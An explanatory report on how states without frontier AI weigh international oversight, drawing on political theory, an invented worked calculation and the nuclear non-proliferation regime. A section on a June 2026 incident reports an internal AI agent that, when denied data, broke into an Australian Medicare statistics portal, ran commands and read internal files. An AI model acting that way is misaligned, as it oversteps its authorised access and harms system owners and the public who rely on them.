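# How states without frontier AI view international oversight of its development

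## Which states are outside the frontier, and what oversight is proposed?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest versions of ChatGPT and Claude. These models write software, answer questions in most fields and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of them, but people use them in almost every country, and an accident or misuse can do harm far from where a model was built. Governments, United Nations officials and researchers have therefore proposed international oversight of frontier AI development, which means setting rules and checking that developers and states follow them.

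All but two of the UN's 193 member states have no frontier AI company. International oversight could protect them from disorder, meaning harm from frontier AI that no authority restrains, through accidents, misuse, loss of control over a system, or an arms race. It could also expose them to domination, meaning that others would have the power to interfere with them at will, and they would have no say or remedy. This could happen, for example, through gatekeeping, the use of safety rules to decide who may build or use advanced AI. How these governments weigh protection against the risk of domination affects whether a treaty or an institution could win wide support.

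### The two frontier states

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counts notable AI models by country, using data from the research group Epoch AI. For 2025, it attributes 50 models to the United States, 30 to China, five to South Korea and one each to Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, some for their historical importance or citations, so "notable" covers more models than "frontier". A model also counts for every country where one of its authors works. Both practices probably make frontier development look more spread out across countries than it is.

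The United States is far ahead of other countries in AI investment and hardware. Private AI investment there reached $285.9 billion in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web (2026), and Stanford HAI counts 5,427 American data centres, more than ten times the number in any other country. China qualifies as a frontier state because its models perform nearly as well as American ones. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, a gap that a single release can change.

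A frontier state is one whose own companies train models at this level. Every other state is non-frontier, even if it has good universities, a chip industry or large data centres. Some cases are awkward to classify. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, but an American company owns it. France has Mistral, and South Korea has LG AI Research, which released four of the notable models of 2025, but neither company leads the field. The United Arab Emirates has capital and data centres but relies on American chips. All four count as non-frontier, but each has an industry that strict limits on development might hurt, which may influence its government's statements. Taiwan also trains no frontier model, although a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and it has no seat at the UN.

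### Middle powers and poorer states

A middle power is a non-frontier state with enough wealth, industry or diplomatic weight to influence outcomes when it acts with others. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), a commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, offers the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand. That is too narrow for diplomacy because it excludes Norway, Finland and Singapore, which have all been active on AI.

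Middle powers mainly lack secure access. The commentary argues that their plans depend on computing power, model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and paid connections to other countries' systems, and that they control none of these. TSMC's position suggests that "none" goes too far, but it is about right for most of them. In November 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others urged "mid-sized economies" to cooperate on advanced models, warning that countries unable to build their own "will have to choose between dependence and weakness" (quoted in the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI*, 2025). A government that accepts this advice has reason to want both restraint on the leaders and room to catch up with them. Many are trying to catch up. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 report finds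 more governments pursuing "sovereign AI", meaning national control over models, data and computing.

Poorer and smaller states are much further from the frontier. Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have access to the internet, while the cost of training a leading model may reach a billion dollars by 2027. By July 2025 about 13 African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy. Poor and small states would lose nothing today from a ceiling on the size of training runs, but they could lose a good deal from rules on who may buy chips or use the best models, or from standards that foreign regulators wrote with richer economies in mind.

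The term Global South covers the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, as they group themselves in diplomacy. It includes India, Brazil and South Africa, which are also middle powers, as well as states that have hardly any AI industry.

### Four forms of oversight

Proposals for oversight differ mainly in who holds the power to write and enforce the rules.

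| Form | Who writes the rules | Who checks them | What a non-frontier state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal body, open to all states and normally under the UN | Member states, by negotiation | The body's staff, if a treaty gives them the power | Speak, vote, and bargain for seats and assistance |
| Group of willing states | The founding states, often with companies | National testing institutes or independent evaluators | Shape the text if invited early; later, sign it as it stands |
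| Management by the two leading powers | Washington and Beijing | Each side checks the other | Lobby one of them; trade alignment for access |
| Self-regulation by companies under national law | Companies, within limits that their own governments set | Companies and national regulators | Regulate use at home; bargain with access to its market |

Verification means checking, by inspection, monitoring or testing, that states and developers keep their commitments. An inspector might examine a data centre's records, or an evaluator might test a model before release to see whether it can break into computer networks. A capability threshold is a defined level of model ability that triggers an obligation or a meeting of states. For instance, if a model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, its developer might have to hold back the release and notify other governments. Capacity-building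 is help with computing power, skills, data and institutions, so that a country can use, test and govern AI. It matters for verification as well as development, because a government without its own evaluators has to rely on a developer or a richer state to tell it whether a model is below the threshold.

The best-known statement of the universal form is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (September 2026). In it, leaders ask UN members to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But the phrase "enable verification"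 leaves open who would do the inspecting. The Swiss outlet cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* goes beyond the text the leaders signed, describing an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks itself.

There is also a legal obstacle. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI reported that the people it consulted thought treaty obligations would have to come before any international mechanism for verification or enforcement. Two years before the Call, they did not yet see the case for such a mechanism. A universal body appeals to small states because it gives them formal equality with large ones. Its weakness is that a frontier state can decline to join, or can join and stall its work.

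On 9 November 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to maintain a means of shutting systems down. Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a common public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). All six governments are non-frontier states, and they obtained these promises from American companies even though the US government did not sign. The Chinese government, Google and Meta did not sign either, and BetaKit could not say how anyone would enforce the commitments.

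The usual argument for small groups does not fit well when the leading developers' home states are absent. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, which Adan wrote before the first AI summit in 2023, gives three reasons why rich countries prefer small groups: a few similar states agree sooner, most of the danger originates in a few places, and good rules spread later. The second reason assumes that the leading developers' home states take part. Adan favoured early inclusion, partly because two earlier treaty projects, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, seem to have faltered because the countries their sponsors had left out mistrusted them.

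Under great-power-led oversight, the United States, China or both would have the main say over the rules. The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 is the nearest existing example of joint management, but one power can also act alone. Under President Biden, the United States drew up a framework, since withdrawn, that let only a favoured set of countries import large numbers of frontier chips. A mid-2025 commentary in AI Frontiers outlines what other countries could do under great-power control. If both powers restrict access to their best models, a middle power has to choose a patron and prove that it can keep what it receives secure. If they compete for customers instead, it needs revenue and may be able to deal with both. Low-income countries have particularly little leverage. These are one commentator's scenarios, but in both of them a non-frontier state's choices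 depend heavily on what the two powers decide.

Self-regulation under national law is roughly what exists now. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), published by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy centre, concludes that every major power "chose innovation over accountability" in 2025 and notes that the Trump administration rolled back most of its predecessor's safety rules. But national law need not be weak. According to cash.ch, Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch told reporters that the European Union and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing statutes, whereas a world treaty would take years. This option is available to governments that have a large market or host the companies. Okolo and Raji describe how EU rules spread abroad through the "Brussels effect", which leaves poorer countries conforming to standards that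 often overlook their priorities.

When a frontier state acts under its own law, the effects also reach other countries. In June 2026, a US government directive forced Anthropic to take its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. SecurityWeek reported that the dispute fuelled European distrust of American dominance in AI.

### The 118 states outside earlier initiatives

The figure on exclusion that diplomats and analysts cite most often comes from the same UN advisory body, which reported in September 2024 that 118 of the 193 member states were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. The seven were the OECD and G20 AI principles (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024), the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a G7 ministers' statement (2023), and the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley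 (2023) and Seoul (2024). The 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

The advisory body counted a state as taking part in an initiative only if the state had endorsed the text individually, so membership of the European Union or the African Union did not count. It also left out everything done through the UN, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all seven initiatives, which is unsurprising because one of the seven texts is a G7 statement. The figure of 118 states that belonged to none is more reliable, because a single endorsement was enough to remove a state from that group.

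More than 100 countries attended the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, and about 60 signed its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (reproduced by the Canadian Prime Minister's Office, 2025), which includes a commitment to help developing countries build AI capacity. Adding the statement to the sample would probably lower the figure of 118. In May 2026, G7 digital ministers welcomed wider developing-country membership in the group of states associated with their Hiroshima AI Process, a scheme under which companies report how they manage risks.

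The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) explains that the UN has since set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, following the advisory body's recommendations. These give every member state somewhere to speak, but they cannot change the count of 118 countries, which excludes UN initiatives. Having somewhere to speak also does not guarantee influence. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says India and the African Union took an active part in the Paris summit, but still finds that over 100 countries have no meaningful voice.

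### How to read a government's attitude

The figure of 118 counts the governments that took part in none of the seven initiatives, but it is a poor guide to their opinions. A government may be absent because it disliked the initiatives or because nobody invited it. Other kinds of evidence can mislead in similar ways.

Speeches are the fullest source because governments can explain their reasons and fears in them. But speeches commit a government to little, and speakers tailor them to the audience and the moment. In February 2025 President Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI, and the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. By November 2026 Macron was warning of real risks to collective security. Either occasion alone would give a misleading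 picture of French policy.

A signature is better evidence of a government's position than a speech, provided one reads the text, because it commits the government to specific words. Refusals to sign are harder to interpret. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the 2025 Paris statement. Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* reports that Vice-President JD Vance had complained of excessive regulation, while a British spokesperson objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance". The United States thus appeared to want less oversight than the statement offered, and Britain more. However, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* gives Britain's reason as "national interest".

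Signatures are also easy to miscount. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025) counts 60 signatories to the statement, while The Brussels Times counts 58, because ThePrint includes organisations. The 22 names under the September 2026 Call represent 20 states and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Attendance is even weaker evidence. The leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone attended the November 2026 meeting in Paris, but BetaKit lists none of their countries among the signatories.

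In a recorded vote, every UN member considers the same text on the same day, so the results can be used to compare countries, including those that never give speeches on AI. This works only if some countries dissent. The General Assembly unanimously adopted its March 2024 resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so that decision is little evidence of how much oversight any state would accept. Governments may also vote to side with a regional bloc, or to support or oppose a resolution's sponsor, and Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding.

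Membership usually requires fees, staff or reporting, so a state that remains a member probably values what it gets, though it may value money, contacts or standing more than oversight. Non-membership is the least reliable sign of a state's views on oversight, because many of these organizations choose their members. Mexico, Turkey, Colombia and Costa Rica are in the OECD and most developing countries are not, for reasons that long predate any view about frontier AI.

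## Why would such a state want oversight and also fear it?

A government may want protection from the dangers of frontier AI and still distrust whoever offers it. Writers on international politics have long recognized this mix of motives, usually where a superpower offers protection from war. Hedley Bull and David Lake explain why weaker states might accept the leadership of stronger ones, and Philip Pettit explains what they risk by doing so. None of the three was writing about frontier AI, so applying their ideas to it takes some interpretation.

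### Order from the great powers

In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, argued that states can have order without a government above them because they share certain institutions. These are settled practices more than organisations: diplomacy, international law, the balance of power, war within limits, and a special role for the great powers. In his account, great powers contribute to order partly by keeping a balance among themselves, defusing crises and limiting their wars with each other. They also contribute by using their strength over other states, either together or separately, each in its own sphere of influence.

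A state without frontier AI has good reason to want the United States and China to agree to warn each other of AI accidents or to slow a race. It also has good reason to worry about how the same two governments would use their power over other states, including through export controls on chips and conditions on access to the best models.

Bull thought a state needed more than strength to hold this role. Other states had to recognise its special rights and duties, and they would do so only if it showed some restraint and met some of their demands. In a 1980 essay, he argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were failing to do this.

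In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), the American political scientist David Lake treats authority between states as an exchange. The dominant state supplies order, for example by defending a weaker state or keeping trade routes open. In return, the weaker state gives up some freedom, follows the dominant state's rules and accepts them as legitimate. The exchange lasts only if the weaker state values the order more than the freedom it gave up, and if the dominant state can convince others that it will not abuse its position.

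Lake tested this mainly on the United States. He estimated its authority over other countries from the troops it stationed there, their lack of other allies, their exchange-rate arrangements and their dependence on American trade. Countries under more American authority tended to spend a smaller share of their income on defence and to join American-led wars more often. One would expect both results if these countries were getting protection and giving something in return.

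### What Pettit means by domination

The Irish philosopher Pettit gave the fear its standard modern form in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that one party dominates another when it has the power to interfere arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to consider the interests and opinions of those it affects. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never gives a harsh order, the slave is unfree because he depends on keeping the master's goodwill. A law can restrict people without dominating them if they have enough control over those who make and apply it.

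In a 2010 article, "A Republican Law of Peoples", Pettit extended the idea to states. Other states, international agencies and private bodies such as multinational companies can all dominate a state. Even a universal UN body could therefore dominate its members. If a few of them control its staff and budget, the others may have no more say than they would under direct oversight by the great powers.

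On this view, a government can reasonably object to an arrangement that has never harmed it. Suppose Washington let every friendly country use its best models but could withdraw them with a day's notice and no explanation. Those countries would lose nothing at first, but they would hesitate to oppose Washington on trade or defence. Published criteria, a vote on the rules, a right of appeal and a workable alternative supplier would each reduce the problem. Intrusive inspection, by contrast, need not be domination if the inspected state helped to write the rules and the inspectors apply them to everyone. Unequal rules are harder to defend, as half a century of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty has shown.

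### Compliance without consent

The main objection to Lake is that weak states often comply because they must. A small country that buys all its chips and cloud computing from American firms will follow American export rules whatever it thinks of them, because it may lose access, loans or military help if it refuses. What Lake calls authority would then be coercion, and compliance would not be evidence that the country wants protection. The history of American power gives this objection considerable support. American troops landed in the Dominican Republic, one of Lake's own cases, in 1916 and again in 1965.

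Lake accepted that coercion and authority are hard to separate, since both produce obedience. But he expected a country that merely feared the United States to arm itself or look for another ally, and the countries in his data tended to do less of both. His argument is fair but incomplete, because a government may also disarm when it thinks resistance is hopeless.

The objection weakens Lake's idea of consent more than it weakens the wider argument. A state that obeys under pressure plainly has cause to fear domination, and it may also want protection, but its obedience does not prove that it does. Better evidence comes from steps a government could easily have avoided, such as proposing an institution, paying for its own model evaluators or refusing a text that its patron supports.

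### An Australian health portal, June 2026

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, was researching public medical spending. It was an internal version without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance.

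The agent found that, without an account or password, it could use the portal's public reporting page to make the server carry out its instructions. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent also viewed non-public aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. Some reports date the breach to 18 June, which was the date in California at the time.

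OpenAI had a record of the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past test and training runs for misbehaviour. It notified Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email the following afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, 92 days after the breach. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 more before telling Australia. The other nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the prime minister's office hearing about the breach. That day, a ministerial adviser asked Services Australia whether it had told the country's new AI Safety Institute, and it said it had not.

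Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney and called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he explained the email by saying staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He said OpenAI would in future notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident. It had begun to monitor models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

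In the hearing's most important exchange, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that his company had looked for similar intrusions into Australian government systems and found none. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both companies acknowledged they could choose whether to notify a government, and that both said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so.

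The damage was slight, so the case is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence of how much states depend on AI companies to disclose incidents. Australia has a capable signals intelligence agency and round-the-clock security analysts, but it learned that a foreign company's unreleased model had entered a government server because the company, OpenAI, chose to disclose it. In Pettit's terms, this dependence is a form of domination by a private body, even though OpenAI meant no harm. A government with fewer security staff would probably depend on such disclosures even more.

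Australia responded first at the national level. On 10 November, Albanese announced a safety regulator that would enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). Companies would have to notify the government quickly when a model behaved in ways its developers did not intend, or face fines. The regulator would also evaluate models independently. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. In November it was still unclear whether the June intrusion had broken any existing Australian law.

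The plan relies on companies wanting Australian customers, and even then Australia may struggle to inspect a model that a foreign company has not released, as was the case in June. Technology policy experts expected tougher Australian AI laws to further strain relations with the United States, which a ban on social media for teenagers had already tested, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). International verification could give Australia a way to check what happens inside foreign laboratories, which its own regulator might lack. It would also let Australia ask for those checks without confronting its main ally alone.

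### Who may use the strongest models

Two weeks before the breach, Australia had been subject to a different kind of decision, about who could use a powerful AI model. Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release because of how well it could find security flaws in software. At first only the American and British governments and about 50 American companies could use it. Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries, including the Australian government, according to Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a notice on the website of an Australian member of parliament. On those figures, more than 170 UN member states had no organisation with access.

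Access to Mythos mattered because the same skill serves attack and defence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) noted on 30 April that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had used the model to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in a single release. Earlier AI-assisted work had found about a tenth as many. A government inside the scheme could search its own systems in the same way and repair them before attackers had similar tools, while one outside had to wait, or rely on others to find and fix the flaws in the products it used. Ordinary precautions still gave an excluded country some protection, since the agency also observed that Mythos often got stuck in networks divided into well-separated parts.

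Anthropic's restriction was a form of gatekeeping, but it also protected the countries that could not use the model by keeping it away from criminals. However, an American company decided which governments it could trust, and the governments it left out could not vote on the criteria or appeal. Pakistan has warned the UN about this kind of exclusion. Pettit's test would allow a restriction on dangerous models but would require somebody to answer to the excluded states for how it works.

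Governments that already have access to frontier models can lose it. Foreign users had no say in the US directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. An aligned country whose cyber defences had come to rely on either model would have had no more access to it than a rival.

An AI Frontiers article suggested in mid-2025 that the leverage gained by withholding AI models depends on how far they are ahead of those that anyone can download. It estimated that the leading open models were roughly half a year behind. If the gap is that short, a threat to cut off access is less effective, because the excluded state can wait or use a substitute. In cyber defence, though, half a year is a long time to leave flaws unpatched when others can already find them. A wider gap would make other countries more dependent on a patron.

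According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, a country that aligns fully with one power can use the best technology sooner and at lower cost, and it gains some security. The institute's main example is the United Arab Emirates, which became the first international partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project, and used its capital and energy to get good terms. In return, an aligned country may have to adopt its patron's standards even when it dislikes them, and it loses access to the rival's technology. It is also vulnerable if the patron changes its mind. This resembles Lake's exchange of order for compliance, except that the patron supplies computing power instead of troops.

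The institute recommends that aligned countries write the terms down, including the conditions under which the patron may suspend access. Written terms would limit the patron's otherwise unlimited power, though the partners would remain unequal. The limits would hold only if the weaker side had some way to enforce the agreement, and against a superpower it often would not.

Australian officials have sought a stronger position than that of a customer. Information Age reports that the country's main cybersecurity agencies want companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to train models in Australia, so that the government gains "access and influence" over them. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, the commentator Webb defines AI sovereignty partly as access to systems that a country can rely on, and warns that building its own would be "incredibly expensive". Both proposals are meant to make losing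 access less likely or less harmful, though neither would make Australia independent.

### Why poorer countries might care

Australia is rich, friendly with Washington and attractive to AI companies. Most of the Global South has none of these advantages, and its governments have more urgent problems. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) acknowledges that poverty, conflict and weak institutions take up much of these governments' attention, but argues that the same problems would make advanced AI more harmful there than elsewhere.

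They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They compare its possible arrival to that of the internet in Myanmar, where less than one per cent of the population was online in 2011 and about 44 per cent by 2020. The technology was designed elsewhere and spread faster than local institutions could adapt. People gained information and new ways to earn a living, but some used the same platforms to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence.

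The economic argument is the most developed. Many poorer countries have grown by offering cheap labour, first in factories and more recently in call centres and information technology. If AI does this newer work for less, companies in rich countries can automate it at home. Better robots could let them do the same with manufacturing. The exporting countries would lose income, and with it some bargaining power, while most of the profits would go to the countries that built the systems.

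The paper also warns that AI will make wars more destructive in regions that already have many. Africa alone had about 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020. The paper predicts that AI will help authoritarian rulers stay in power, make people easier to manipulate where trust in technology is high, and further marginalize local cultures. The last danger it describes is loss of control, because nobody can reliably ensure that the most advanced models act on good values. A failure could kill many people and possibly even cause human extinction. The paper concludes that anyone who cares about people in these countries should try to influence how companies develop AI, as well as how people use it.

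Job loss is a good reason for concern, but not necessarily for supporting frontier oversight. Capability thresholds and model tests might reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and perhaps some military misuse. They would do little for a call-centre worker whose job disappears because the model works as intended. A government worried mainly about jobs may reasonably ask for investment or a share of the profits before it asks for inspections.

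Authoritarian rule is a harder case for the argument, because the paper is about people's interests, but governments negotiate treaties. A ruler who wants better surveillance might see benefits in what the paper describes as a danger. Several of the other harms it lists, including economic dependence and cultural subordination, are closer to domination than to disorder. For a poor country, the absence of oversight can therefore produce both domination and disorder. Whether such countries could do much about this is a separate question, though *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that some of them have more influence than outsiders assume.

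### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show how a government might weigh the two dangers.

Suppose that a non-frontier state fears one AI disaster over the next ten years, which would cost it 100 units. Without oversight, the disaster has probability *p*, so the expected loss is 100*p*. The state can choose between two forms of oversight:

- Great-power rule cuts the probability by 60 per cent but costs the state 5 units in lost autonomy. The expected loss is 40*p* + 5.
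- A universal body cuts the probability by 40 per cent, because it is slower and weaker, but costs only 1 unit in autonomy. The expected loss is 60*p* + 1.

The state picks whichever option has the smallest total loss.

| Invented probability of disaster without oversight | Loss with no oversight | Loss under great-power rule | Loss under a universal body | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5.4 | 1.6 | No oversight |
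| 5% | 5 | 7 | 4 | Universal body |
| 15% | 15 | 11 | 10 | Universal body |
| 30% | 30 | 17 | 19 | Great-power rule |

Each turning point is the value of *p* at which two options have equal losses. The universal body reduces the state's expected damage by 40*p* and its autonomy by 1 unit, so it is better than no oversight when *p* is above 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. Great-power rule reduces expected damage by 60*p* and autonomy by 5 units, so it is better than no oversight when *p* is above 5/60, or about 8.3 per cent. Compared with the universal body, great-power rule reduces expected damage by a further 20*p* and autonomy by a further 4 units, so it is the better of the two when *p* is above 4/20, or 20 per cent.

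Below 2.5 per cent, the state rejects both the universal body and great-power rule. From 2.5 to about 8.3 per cent, it accepts only the universal body. Between 8.3 and 20 per cent, it would accept either but prefers the universal body, and above 20 per cent it prefers great-power rule. The same calculation leads a government in the second range to call for international oversight and to reject a plan from Washington or Beijing, though the two positions may sound inconsistent.

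The turning points depend on how much the state would lose. If Abungu and co-authors are right that a disaster would hurt poorer countries more, the state's loss from one might be 200 units instead of 100. All three turning points would then halve, to 1.25, about 4.2 and 10 per cent, and the state would accept oversight at lower levels of risk. A state that cares more about autonomy would accept oversight only at higher levels of risk. If it loses 10 units under great-power rule instead of 5, and the loss from a disaster is again 100, it prefers that rule to the universal body only when *p* is above 45 per cent.

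Now suppose that the great powers offer only a hotline for reporting accidents to each other, and that this cuts *p* by just 2 per cent. At *p* = 30 per cent, the hotline would reduce the expected loss from 30 to 29.4. If other states still had to give up 5 units of autonomy, they would never accept, because the hotline can save them at most 2 units, even when disaster is certain. It may well cost them no autonomy, in which case they have no reason to oppose it. But it barely helps them, and they would still prefer the universal body whenever *p* is above about 2.6 per cent. The range in which great-power rule was the best choice disappears. A very worried government, which would have accepted strong rule by the two powers, now has the most to gain from a universal body.

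The example can also reproduce the objection about weak states. At *p* = 5 per cent, great-power rule leaves the state worse off, with a loss of 7 instead of 5. Suppose that no universal body is available, and that the great powers punish refusal by withholding models worth 3 units to the state. Refusal now means a loss of 8, so the state complies. It signs to avoid the punishment, though an observer who saw only the signature might conclude that it wanted the protection.

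Pettit might object to giving autonomy a numerical value at all. The 5 units could stand for the expected harm from future interference, but on his account a state is unfree even if the interference never comes. The calculation can still describe how a finance ministry might see the choice, but it doesn't settle whether any benefit would justify a country in accepting domination.

The universal body looks attractive here partly because it cuts the risk by 40 per cent. That is a generous assumption if both frontier states stay outside it. If it cut the risk by only 10 per cent, it would be worth losing 1 unit of autonomy only when *p* was above 10 per cent, and at that level great-power rule on the original terms would already be the better choice.

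## What does nuclear control teach states that are asked to accept unequal rules?

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, both had the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind as a model for the institution proposed in the Call for Control. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays an interview with Politico, Stubb preferred an agency of that kind inside the UN, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved.

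The IAEA carries out most of its inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which accepts that five countries have nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. Nearly every government has joined, and many have complained about the terms ever since.

### The bargain

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise in Article II not to make or acquire them, and in Article III they agree to let the IAEA check all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

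UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* is much stricter on non-nuclear states than on nuclear ones. The first non-nuclear members had 180 days to begin negotiating their inspection agreements and another 18 months to bring them into force. Article VI, on disarmament, has no deadline, and nobody inspects compliance with it.

The division is also close to permanent. Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states, because the treaty limits the category to states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Any of the five can block an amendment. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, which it did in 2003.

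### Inspectors and the Board

The IAEA is older than the NPT. Its Statute, which appears in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), took effect in 1957. It directs the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that countries do not use its help for military purposes. The NPT added the much larger job of checking all the treaty's non-nuclear members.

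The agency calls these checks "safeguards", and they work like an audit. A government reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They look for a gap of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which the agency treats as roughly enough for a first bomb.

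An audit can miss material that a government never declares. Iraq was an NPT member under inspection, yet after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme there. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on AI governance, points out that detecting Iraqi and Iranian nuclear work depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples. The protocol is optional, and Brazil has declined to sign it, arguing that the nuclear powers should first make progress on disarmament.

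The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. Each has voluntarily agreed to let the IAEA inspect sites that the state chooses.

The International Atomic Energy Agency had 180 member states in September 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. All of them sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year, but the 35-seat Board of Governors supervises safeguards. Each year the outgoing Board picks 13 members from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, both worldwide and within their regions. In practice the leading nuclear countries keep their seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, with a quota for each region. Each governor has one vote and no veto, and a simple majority decides most questions.

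The Board also decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement, and it can report a breach to the UN Security Council. It reported Iran to the Council in February 2006 by 27 votes to three, with five abstentions. Brazil, Egypt and India voted in favour, so developing countries have sometimes supported enforcement against another developing country. But the five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons also hold vetoes in the Security Council, which they can use to protect themselves and their friends.

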